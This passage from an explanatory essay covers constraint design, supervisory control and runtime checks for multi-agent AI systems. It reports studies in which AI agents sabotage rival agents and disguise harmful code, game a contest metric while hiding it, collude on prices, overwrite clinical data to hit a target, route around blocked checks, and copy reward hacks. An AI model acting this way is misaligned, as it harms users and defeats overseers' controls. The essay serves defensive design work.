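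The $1,000 limit would connect all ten agents in this way, so a price or a pool suits it better. For larger problems, approximate algorithms keep the messages few and short but may produce a worse plan.

### Language models as problem solvers

A solver can't use a request such as "don't restart anything customers need during the football final" until someone turns it into numerical penalties. *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Mahmud, Goldfajn and Zilberstein, 2025) explores several ways for language models to help. These range from having the model interpret a person's instructions while a standard algorithm does the optimising, to having the model itself decide on the steps of the algorithm.

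*Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models solve such problems themselves. Each of its 15 networks had 16 agents. In one task, like the shop's restart problem, connected agents had to choose different colours. In another, the agents had to form pairs. Some agents received only the task, as in the 2025 benchmark AgentsNet. Others also received part or all of a known algorithm, in pseudocode or plain language.

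On the easier versions of the tasks, ordinary code running the algorithm solved every case. Without guidance, the best of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average error of 1.99 on the colouring task, on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect. With pseudocode for the algorithm's helper functions, its error fell to 0.34. But on the pairing task, the complete pseudocode raised Gemini's error from 1.03 to 2.61. According to the paper's abstract, partial pseudocode consistently helped, but the detailed results are mixed, and guidance made little difference to one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B.

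Code did not always perform best on the harder versions. An exhaustive search ran out of communication rounds before finishing, and some of the Gemini agents did better. The models were small or are now old, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But code's perfect score on the easier versions is another reason to leave simple algorithms to ordinary code.

Language-model agents may also pursue something other than the joint goal. *Colosseum* (2026) uses DCOPs to study collusion, in which a coalition of agents gives weight to a second objective of its own. DCOPs are useful here because an auditor can calculate how much the coalition's choices worsen the result for the whole group.

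Agents can also coordinate by telling one another how their decisions would change if conditions changed. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol in which each agent shares its decision along with a *sensitivity*. For example, a shop that orders 120 units might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. Neighbouring agents combine these sensitivities, by arithmetic or with a language model, and use the result to adjust shared quantities such as a target stock level. The search agent's reply to the surcharge, one server fewer for each extra dollar, is also a sensitivity.

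Chopra and colleagues compared the protocol with agents that shared only their decisions and reasons. One test was the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next. Deliveries take time, so a small change in customer demand can cause large swings further up the chain. When demand doubled in the fourth round, the chain steadied within three or four rounds with the protocol, but took more than ten without it. The protocol cut the total cost from $7,300 to $4,251, while combining the sensitivities by arithmetic alone brought it to $4,680.

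Another test, Fishbanks, is closer to the shop's problem because 12 fishing companies share one stock of fish. The protocol kept the stock above a critical level for two seasons longer, but the stock still collapsed. The companies knew more about one another's plans, but nothing stopped them from collectively overfishing.

These results come from only three to five trials per setting with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The protocol also assumes that agents cooperate and act synchronously. In the shop, an agent could exaggerate how badly it needs servers and get more than it should. If a program blocks the 101st server, the budget may still be divided poorly, but the exaggeration can't push the total above $1,000.

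## Checking that the constraints can all be met together

Before the sale, the owner might give each of the ten services a rule to run at least eleven servers. Eleven servers cost $110 an hour, so any one rule can be met within the joint limit of $1,000. So can any nine, because they use 99 servers and leave one for the tenth service. But meeting all ten costs $1,100, and an owner who tested the rules one at a time, in pairs, or even nine at a time would miss the conflict.

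The owner can catch this conflict by adding up the minimums. Other conflicts are harder to see, and the owner can look for them by asking four questions in order:

1. Can the shop satisfy all the constraints at once?
2. Can each agent still do its work?
3. Can the group get stuck even if every agent obeys the rules?
4. Does each agent observe enough to comply?

If the answer to the first question is no, there is no need to ask the others. When there are too many constraints to check by hand, a constraint solver can search for a combination of values that satisfies them all. If none exists, many solvers can identify a small group of constraints that conflict, which shows the owner where to start relaxing them.

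### Two agents and two files

An example with two agents makes the other three questions easier to follow. Suppose the checkout and stock agents share an order file and a stock file. When a customer buys something, the checkout agent takes the order file, then the stock file, and updates both. When goods turn out to be damaged, the stock agent takes the stock file, then the order file, and changes the orders it can no longer fill.

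Three rules keep the files consistent. Only one agent may hold a file at a time, an agent must hold both files before it changes either, and it must keep each file until it has finished. The shop can satisfy all three rules at once, for instance when both agents are idle. The table shows every combination of the two agents' possible states.

| | Stock agent idle | Stock agent holds the stock file | Stock agent holds both files |
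| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Checkout idle** | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| **Checkout holds the order file** | Fine | Stuck | Impossible |
| **Checkout holds both files** | Fine | Impossible | Impossible |

In the stuck state, each agent waits for the file the other holds. This is a deadlock, although both agents have obeyed every rule.

The owner could prevent it by letting each agent access only its own file. But then neither agent could ever hold both files, which it must do to finish an update, so this rule fails the second question.

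### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied rules that pass this test. They were considering a plan to put about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department, in a Stanford building. No single programmer could plan for every encounter between the robots. If the robots settled each encounter as it arose, they might have to negotiate at every step or might overload a central arbiter.

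A *social law* is a set of rules, fixed in advance, that forbids some actions and leaves the rest to each agent. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, and they don't have to negotiate or ask anyone. Each programmer gives up plans that involve driving on the left, but can rely on other robots to keep right.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out such laws for robots on a square grid. At each step, a robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is, and two robots on the same square have collided. Their first law is for robots that can't sense one another. It makes all of them follow the same loop, which on a grid of four by four visits the squares in this order:

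| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Row 4** | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Row 3** | 8 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 13 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| **Row 1** | 14 | 15 | 16 | 1 |

From square 16, the loop returns to square 1. All the robots move one square at a time and never stop, so the gaps between them stay the same and they can't collide. Every robot also reaches every square. But a robot going from square 1 to square 16, right next to it, needs 15 steps. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, such a trip takes 999,999 steps. The robots can't choose their route, so the law amounts to a command.

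The second law is for robots that can see one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the squares. Streets in odd rows run right and those in even rows left, while odd columns run down and even columns up. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on a column does. A rule of giving way to the right could leave four robots stuck at a crossroads if they arrived from four sides, each waiting for the next. A robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block, it follows a stricter route that keeps it from catching up with the robot ahead.

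A robot that would need *t* steps on an empty grid now needs at most *t* + 2*n*, plus a smaller term, where *n* is the length of the grid's side. On the 1,000 by 1,000 grid, a trip of 1,000 steps takes at most roughly 3,000 steps. The guarantee holds if the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*, so it would cover about thirty robots here.

Most of the extra time comes from a long wait inside the block, which saves energy because it spares the robots repeated stops and starts. If the first move after a stop uses only 1.5 times as much energy as any other move, the robots can skip the wait and finish in about 1.5*t*. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots that need little energy to accelerate may be more valuable than robots with a sophisticated way to communicate.

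### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz also defined a *useful* law. The designer lists the *focal states*, the situations an agent may need to reach. A law is useful if an agent can get from any focal state to any other by a legal plan, whatever the other agents do within the law. The law must therefore forbid enough to stop other agents from spoiling the plan, but not so much that the agent has no legal plan left.

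Finding a useful law has been proved to be *NP-complete*. A program can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. With 30 actions that a law could forbid or allow, there are about a billion possible laws.

The proof translates *3-SAT*, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into a choice of laws. An agent has to complete a series of tasks and can try each in three ways. Each way works only if the law forbids its opposite, much as driving on the right is safe only if nobody may drive on the left. A prohibition that makes one task possible may therefore rule out the only workable way of doing another. The designer has to choose prohibitions that leave every task at least one way that works.

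The designer has to find a law only once, before the agents start, which makes the result less discouraging. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found conditions that make the search much faster. One set limits the number of focal states, the options in each state and the length of the plans. Another requires each agent to consist of separate parts, each affected by only a few laws. A shop owner can also copy a law that works elsewhere and check it, which is easier than finding a new one. But the owner has to repeat the check whenever the agents' abilities or tasks change.

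Several useful laws may exist for the same system. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) studied how to choose among them, preferring laws that are simple and forbid little.

### Forbidding as little as possible

Control theory has a systematic way to forbid no more than necessary. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce, such as "checkout takes the order file, stock agent takes the stock file". A *supervisor* monitors these events and determines after each one which events to forbid next. It never commands an event, just as the governor blocks a drone's plans but proposes none.

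In the two-file example, the agents can enter the stuck state in only two ways, so the supervisor forbids both. The checkout agent may not take the order file while the stock agent holds the stock file, and the stock agent may not take the stock file while the checkout agent holds the order file. The other five possible states remain allowed. A supervisor that never let the checkout agent start would also prevent the deadlock, but it would forbid far more.

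Some events are beyond the supervisor's control, such as a breakdown or a lost message. Let *L* be all the sequences that can happen, *K* the permitted ones together with all their beginnings, and Σ<sub>u</sub> the events that the supervisor can't forbid. A supervisor can enforce *K* only if:

> *K*Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

The left side contains every possible sequence made up of a permitted sequence followed by an uncontrollable event. If all of these are also permitted, the set of permitted sequences is *controllable*.

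Suppose a warehouse scanner takes the stock file for the stock agent whenever it reads a damaged item and the file is free, and the supervisor can't prevent this. If the checkout agent holds the order file at that moment, the agents deadlock. The supervisor can avoid this only by never letting the checkout agent take the order file, but then the shop can't sell anything.

The owner can fix this by having the checkout agent take the stock file first. The scanner then finds the file in use and waits until the sale is complete.

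If the owner's chosen *K* isn't controllable, it still contains a largest controllable set, which may be empty, because the union of controllable sets is also controllable. The supervisor that enforces this largest set is the *least restrictive* one, since it allows the agents every sequence that any safe supervisor could allow.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, by Ramadge and Wonham, also requires a supervisor to be *nonblocking*, meaning that the agents can always complete their tasks from whatever state they are in. It points out that two supervisors that are each nonblocking may not be nonblocking when combined. Suppose the finance department requires every agent to take the order file first, and the warehouse requires every agent to take the stock file first. Either rule alone prevents deadlock, but under both, no agent may take either file first, so all work stops.

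The main practical obstacle is the number of states. If each of the shop's ten agents can be in any of five states, the group can be in any of 5<sup>10</sup> states, or nearly ten million. Designers can often avoid building the whole model by writing a small supervisor for each rule and checking that the supervisors don't conflict. In an example with three machines and a storage area, Ramadge and Wonham replaced one supervisor of 96 states with four small ones that had the same effect.

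Few companies use the method. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, attribute this to engineers' lack of experience with such models and, more seriously, a lack of suitable software. But they list some impressive applications, including an MRI scanner's patient table, whose model has over six billion states.

The method may suit language-model agents even though nobody can write down every state of a language model. The owner only has to model what the agents do to shared resources, such as taking and releasing files, and the supervisor doesn't have to predict which permitted action an agent will choose.

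### What each agent has to observe

A supervisor that watches every agent is itself a central component. The owner could instead give each agent its own supervisor, which sees only some events and can block only some. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) gives the exact condition, called *co-observability*, under which such supervisors can enforce a constraint on the whole system. Whenever a step would be illegal, at least one supervisor that can block it must have seen enough to know it is illegal.

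The two files fail this test if each supervisor observes only its own agent. The stock agent's supervisor can detect when the stock file is in use, but it can't stop the checkout agent. The checkout agent's supervisor can stop that agent, but it can't detect whether the stock file is free. If it lets the checkout agent start anyway, the agents may deadlock, and if it never does, the shop sells nothing.

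One remedy is for the agents to communicate. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) gives a method for choosing which events supervisors should report to one another. In its example, a tunnel is blocked, and the supervisors of nearby streets have to close those streets even though they see nothing wrong on them. In the shop, each agent could announce when it takes a file. But messages take time, and if both agents take their first files before either announcement arrives, they are stuck again.

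Changing the rule works better here. If both agents always take the stock file first, neither has to track what the other is doing. Whichever agent gets the stock file can always go on to the order file, while the other waits for the stock file.

A program can check co-observability in reasonable time if the number of supervisors is fixed. *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number can grow, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder.

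If the check fails, the owner might ask whether local supervisors could enforce some stricter version of the constraint without ever blocking the system. This question is *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (Tripakis, 2001) proves a related result about observers who pool their records. Each observer sends its full record to a coordinator, who must decide whether the system behaved legally. With one observer, a program can determine whether the record will always be enough to decide this, but with two or more, no program can do so in every case.

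Pooled records may not show which of two events in different places happened first. The checkout agent's log records that it took the order file, and the stock agent's log records that it took the stock file, but without a shared clock, the logs don't show which agent acted first.

These results apply to methods that must work for every possible system, with runs of any length. A program can still check a small system exhaustively if its runs have a maximum length, and it may settle many larger cases. But the results are a good reason to prefer rules that each agent can follow from what it sees, such as a fixed order for taking files.

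### How language models handled a deadlock

The problem with the two files is a small version of the *dining philosophers*, a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at once, nobody can eat.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave the dining philosophers problem to five language models, with the same model playing all the philosophers in each run. When the agents acted at the same time without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25% (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. Identical agents in identical positions tend to reach for the fork on the same side, and random choices break that pattern.

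Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini, the model that had done worst:

| Condition | Runs that ended in deadlock |
| --- | --- |
| Standard instructions | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| A rule that some philosophers take the left fork first and others the right | 0% |
| Advice to wait a random time before taking a fork | 0% |

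Each of these figures comes from 20 or 30 runs, so the true rate could be several per cent even where the measured rate is zero. The benchmark also counted a deadlock as soon as every fork was in use and no agent had two. The agents could still have put their forks down, so some of these runs might have recovered. Still, a one-paragraph instruction about which fork to take first worked as well as three rounds of discussion, without any messages between the agents.

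The agents also sometimes failed when they took turns, even though taking turns made deadlock easy to avoid. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of these runs, mainly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out. A nonblocking design only guarantees that agents can finish, so the owner should also give them a deadline.

### Conflict, congestion and collusion

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test of agents with incompatible goals. Three copies of the same Claude model each had instructions to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

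All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage one another. They disabled the other agents' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first won by force and then undone its actions.

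Asking the first of the four questions would have exposed the conflict before any agent started, because one program can't be fully rewritten in three languages. But only someone who sees all three instructions can ask it, and three users of a shared system may never compare theirs.

The sabotage happened because the agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. The impossible task alone doesn't explain it, since an agent can fail at one without attacking anyone. Many of the agents that worked out what the others wanted apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. Telling the agents about one another at the start would probably have prevented much of the damage, though Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

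In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with up to 30 requests a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A prior check could have helped here if the owner had treated requests as a shared resource. If the shop's system can handle 100 requests a second, ten agents that each send 30 will overload it with 300. The owner could cap each agent at ten requests a second. Letting the agents know one another's goals would probably have helped less, because an agent that held back would have lost its place to the others.

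Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently named their branch of a project "mvp-game-loop". This is a reason to consider, for any action a rule allows, what would happen if every agent took it at once.

The third experiment was a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. That evidence is weaker, because sellers with equal costs may also arrive at the same price by competing hard. How far the price stayed above cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't give that figure.

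None of the four questions would have revealed the collusion. The sellers' goals were compatible, every agent could do its work, and none got stuck. The agents also understood one another's goals very well, which made it easier for them to cooperate at the buyers' expense. The system lacked a constraint to protect the buyers, such as a maximum margin over cost.

### Settling conflicts while the agents work

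No check catches every conflict, so agents also need a way to settle those that remain. Most methods give some power back to a central authority, but they differ in how much and how often.

| Method | How it settles the dispute over the files | What it needs from a centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order | Both agents take the stock file first | One rule, written in advance |
| Priority | The stock agent gives up its file to the checkout agent | A ranking of the agents |
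| First come, first served | The agent that asked first gets both files | A shared record of requests |
| Leases | Each agent's hold on a file lapses after ten seconds | A program that takes files back |
| Negotiation | The agents exchange messages until they agree | Only a channel for messages |
| Arbitration | A third party decides who goes first | A decision in every dispute |

A fixed order is the method that takes the least work if the owner knows in advance what the agents will share. If the agents later start to use a third file, the owner has to add it to the order.

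Priority can handle cases the owner didn't foresee, but whoever sets the ranking decides which agents have to wait. If the checkout agent always goes first, the stock agent may get no turn all evening, and the shop will keep selling damaged goods. The owner can prevent this by raising an agent's priority as it waits.

Taking back a file, whether by priority or because a lease has lapsed, also requires a way to undo half-finished changes. If both leases lapse together and both agents retry immediately, they may get stuck again, so each should wait a random time before retrying.

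Negotiation leaves the decision to the agents, but it is slow and not fully reliable. In the three-round version of the philosophers' problem, Gemini's agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

Arbitration is the most flexible method, but it also returns the most control to the centre. It works well if disputes are rare, but an arbiter that receives too many falls behind, like an overloaded coordinator. The owner can use a fixed order for common cases and keep the arbiter for the rest.

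Agents may also invent their own way to settle a conflict. In several of Anthropic's runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

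The contest ended the fighting, but nobody had authorised the agents to decide which user should get their way. Methods such as priority and fixed order can settle which agent uses a file first, because both agents still finish their work, but they can't reconcile goals that exclude each other. An agent that discovers such a conflict should stop changing the shared system and report the conflict to someone with authority over all the users involved, even if the work has to wait for an answer.

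## Making AI agents keep to their constraints

Constraints that fit together are still no use if the agents break them. Suppose the shop has this rule:

> No change to customer data without a backup less than an hour old.

A backup program copies the data every half hour. One day it crashes after finishing a backup at 16:50. At 18:00, the messages agent has 500 customers' addresses to correct. The latest backup is 70 minutes old, so the agent should request a new one and wait for it to finish before changing anything.

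The owner can try to enforce the rule through the agent's instructions, its model's training or the tools it may use. A *runtime check*, a program outside the agent, can examine each action before it takes effect and block those that break the rule. The owner can also check the results afterwards.

| Place | Catches | Misses | Costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Mistakes by an agent that would keep the rule if it knew it | Violations by an agent that knows the rule and breaks it | A sentence in the prompt |
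| Training | Reckless changes that no rule mentions, such as emptying a table to fix one entry | The shop's own details, such as the one-hour limit | Many examples, and more training when the rule changes |
| Tool permissions | All changes by agents with no reason to edit customer data | Changes by the messages agent, which has to edit it | Delays when an agent needs a tool it lacks |
| Runtime check | The 18:00 corrections, because the backup is too old | Changes it doesn't recognise, and backups that are recent but empty | A short delay for each action, and a halt while backups are failing |
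| Check on results | Backups that won't restore, and logged changes that got past everything else | Changes missing from the log, and it finds the rest only after the harm | Storage and computing time for trial restores |

Permissions are the simplest of these to make reliable. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for drug discovery that gives each agent a list of tools based on its role. An agent that searches the literature can't start a compute-heavy simulation, because the simulation isn't on its list and nothing in its prompt can add it. A permissive mode for debugging gives every agent all the tools, so someone has to remember to switch it off.

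An ordinary permission doesn't depend on the backup's age, but a lease, which expires after a set time, could. The backup program could grant the messages agent access for an hour after each backup. Access from the 16:50 backup would expire at 17:50, so the database would refuse the corrections at 18:00 without examining them.

A runtime check needs more care with timing. If the agent starts a five-minute bulk edit when the backup is 59 minutes old, the edit passes the check, but the backup is 64 minutes old by the time the edit finishes. The check should therefore run before each record is changed, or allow for the length of the job. The backup program should also record its finishing times somewhere the agent can't edit.

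A check on an agent's requests is useless if the agent can reach the data another way. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business platform where every tool request passes through one gateway. The gateway checks the request's format, the user's permissions, the brands and locations affected, the risk, and whether the request is a repeat. Risky requests wait for a person to review them. For larger tasks, a second model reviews the plan beforehand and a third checks the result.

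Reviewing everything this way is expensive, so the platform sorts tasks into three levels of review, and 55% get the lightest. Pan and Hou report that this cut the cost by 58% and the delay by 47% compared with full review, without making the system less safe. Their printed formula for choosing the level mistakenly assigns every task that writes data to the middle level, although the text reserves the highest level for bulk changes. The owner could find a mistake like this by trying the rule on one bulk change.

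### How often agents break rules they know

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety constraints to reach a target. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory value of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. The model Minimax-M2.7 treated these values as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them.

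The benchmark first appeared in December 2025, and a later revision covers 12 newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 had no serious violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 had them in 21% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Nine of the 12 models had rates of at least 25%. The paper's statistical upper bound on Claude Opus 4.7's rate is still about 9%, because there were only 40 scenarios.

Each scenario has one version that requires the result and another that only describes the stakes. Eight models did worse when the result was required, but three, including GPT-5.5, did slightly better. An owner therefore can't prevent violations just by wording a target more gently. In any system that directs agents by results, an agent that can't reach the required result within its limits has a reason to break them.

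Newer models are not always safer. When Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors, the violation rate had risen in four product families and fallen in five. This is another reason to retest an agent after replacing its model.

Where the agent finds the rule also matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a rule. In some runs the user stated the rule, and in others it appeared only in an internal document. Some agents also had instructions to finish the task, and a program sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early.

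| | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pressure to finish | 32.2% broke it | 4.7% broke it |
| Pressure to finish | 43.6% broke it | 8.5% broke it |

These averages combine very different results from individual models. When the models were under pressure to finish and the rule was in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 90%.

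The agents usually knew the rule they broke. In 98% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's tool results before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 such violations, 87 agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before acting. The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for breaking it.

The user's instruction also named the items the rule covered, which may explain part of the difference by making the rule easier to apply. Still, the shop's owner should put the backup rule in the instructions for editing customer data, not just in the shop's manual. Because 8.5% is far too high for changes that nobody can undo, the rule also needs a check outside the agent.

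### A rule language for runtime checks

AgentSpec, in which OpenAI's o1 model wrote its safety rules for robots, is a small language that Wang and colleagues designed for such checks. A rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to test, and the response if they are all true. The backup rule might look like this:

```
rule @recent_backup
trigger change_customer_data
check !backup_newer_than(60)
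enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to change customer data, the program surrounding the model checks for a backup less than 60 minutes old and stops the agent if there is none. A programmer has to write the function `backup_newer_than`, which reads the backup program's log.

The response can also be to ask a person, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. For the 500 addresses, starting a new backup would be more useful than stopping. The rule should then test the condition again, because the new backup may fail too.

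Wang and colleagues first tried their rules on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave it 750 dangerous requests, 30 of each of 25 kinds. It tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. For two kinds of request the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code didn't contain the fault it had been asked to include. Excluding those two kinds, the rules caught 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%. Most of the other misses involved code that could leak secrets indirectly, for example through its timing.

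The paper also reports that 58 of the 333 cases were judged harmless after the flagged code was inspected. About one stop in six was therefore a false alarm that somebody had to spend time on.

In tests, the rules stopped a household robot from carrying out any hazardous task. Without them, it had carried out 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules for a self-driving car prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios. The checks added only milliseconds.

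Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so the results show how well the language handles known dangers. OpenAI's o1 model, which saw only some examples or none, wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios.

### Shields for groups of agents

Checking agents one at a time can miss a violation they commit together. For example, a search agent and a checkout agent might each start a server and together exceed the spending limit.

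Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, developed *shields* for this problem. A shield monitors the agents' chosen actions and replaces any that would break a safety rule, both during and after learning. Shields are much like the supervisors of Ramadge and Wonham.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly et al., 2021) compares one shield for the whole group with several local ones. A single shield has to cover every combination of the agents' actions, so the computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

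Each local shield covers only part of the environment, and agents pass from one shield to the next at the borders. In the experiments, both designs kept the agents safe during learning, and the agents learned about as well as without a shield. But the researchers had to divide the environment by hand, and a poor division can leave a rule uncovered. If the shop had one shield for search and recommendations and another for checkout and payments, neither could enforce the joint spending limit unless the owner first split the limit between them.

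Later work made the division more flexible. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents' shields merge when the agents come close to one another, so distant agents don't need to communicate. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses *assume-guarantee reasoning*, where each agent's shield guarantees something about that agent and relies on guarantees about the others. The two robots that each kept to half of a speed limit depended on each other in the same way.

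*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) proves a guarantee for teams within teams. In its example, an outer supervisor directs two inner teams, each with its own supervisor and two agents. If the system starts in a permitted state, the two agents in each team always agree and the figures the teams publish stay within the outer budget, whatever the supervisors do. But the budget applies only to the published figures, so the teams could still overspend if one of them published less than it spent.

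As with supervisors, the owner of language-model agents can apply shields only to the operations that affect shared resources, such as starting a server.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A rule may also fail because the agent looks for a way around it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an agent that considers an action X the best way to reach its goal. Its designers dislike X and add a penalty to exclude it. The agent may then choose X′, the action most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

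The new action may be just as harmful. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the agent probably chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly on the agent's goal. Similar behaviour is likely to score highly too.

Suppose the messages agent has a target of correcting 500 addresses by 18:30, and a new backup would take 40 minutes. The runtime check prevents it from editing the customer table. The agent could still meet its target by copying the table, correcting the copy and making the shop use that instead. If the owner then banned copies, the agent could store the corrections in a separate file that overrides the table.

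Something similar happened in the office experiments by Lee and colleagues. In 52 of 178 violations that a judge model examined, the agent used an exception path, such as an emergency option, after the tools had blocked the normal one. The documents allowed the exception only in circumstances that didn't apply, but the tools accepted it. These agents broke a rule that the software didn't enforce, rather than finding a gap in its wording.

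This also makes test results a poor guide to how well several layers of protection work together. Suppose an agent tries to break the backup rule in one case out of ten, and the runtime check missed one violation in twenty during tests. If the agent's violations resemble those in the tests, a violation gets through in one case out of 200. But an agent that keeps trying after the check blocks it will tend to arrive at violations the check misses, so the real rate could be much higher.

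One response is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. AgentSpec's rule for pouring liquids allows a robot to pour water only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so it protects a laptop even if nobody thought to mention laptops. But this approach also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to list.

The owner can also apply the rule to the result instead of the method. If the database requires a recent backup before it changes any address the shop will use, the rule applies whether the address is in the original table, a copy or a separate file.

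Designers can also make failure acceptable. The agent has less reason to look for a way around the rule if "I stopped because the backup was too old" counts as a good outcome. Finally, as the second post's title suggests, designers can have the AI learn from the patches by treating each ban as an example of what people object to. A model that had learned why the owner banned the copied table would probably not use the separate file either.

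The objection is convincing when an owner keeps adding bans to an agent that pursues only its target, but less so when a model also tries to respect the purpose of its rules. The zero rate for Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that training can largely produce this behaviour. But an owner can't tell from one benchmark how the model will behave when it meets a new obstacle.

### When agents copy a shortcut

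Agents that see one another's work can also learn to break rules from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one wrong test. A correct program failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, mostly using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

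Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of submitted code, where an automatic check labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents could have copied the cheat because it showed them a method that worked, or because the label suggested it was allowed. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the code the same and changed the label. With a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. The label mattered, but seeing the method seems to have mattered too.

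This limits what a check can achieve if other agents can see what it rejects. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked best early on. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if it had been accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

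The effect also depended on the model and the situation. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheating agent cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found a much smaller effect in tests of 420 teams of three agents, using seven models. The agents cheated in 66% of cases when a scripted teammate admitted to cheating, 56% when it said that it had reported the problem honestly, and 63% when it said nothing.

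These agents saw a short message instead of working code with a label, and each had a different task. Their instructions also said they had already failed three times, and this added pressure may explain why so many cheated even when the teammate was silent. The teammate made a difference only to models that didn't already cheat nearly always or never, so the average understates its effect on those models.

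Ozer and colleagues also told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed their chat. All the agents were instructed not to discuss their tasks, but the teams told about the auditor discussed them twice as often. The shop's owner therefore shouldn't rely on telling agents that someone is watching. It matters more that the shared log doesn't mark a change to customer data as accepted until a program has verified the backup.

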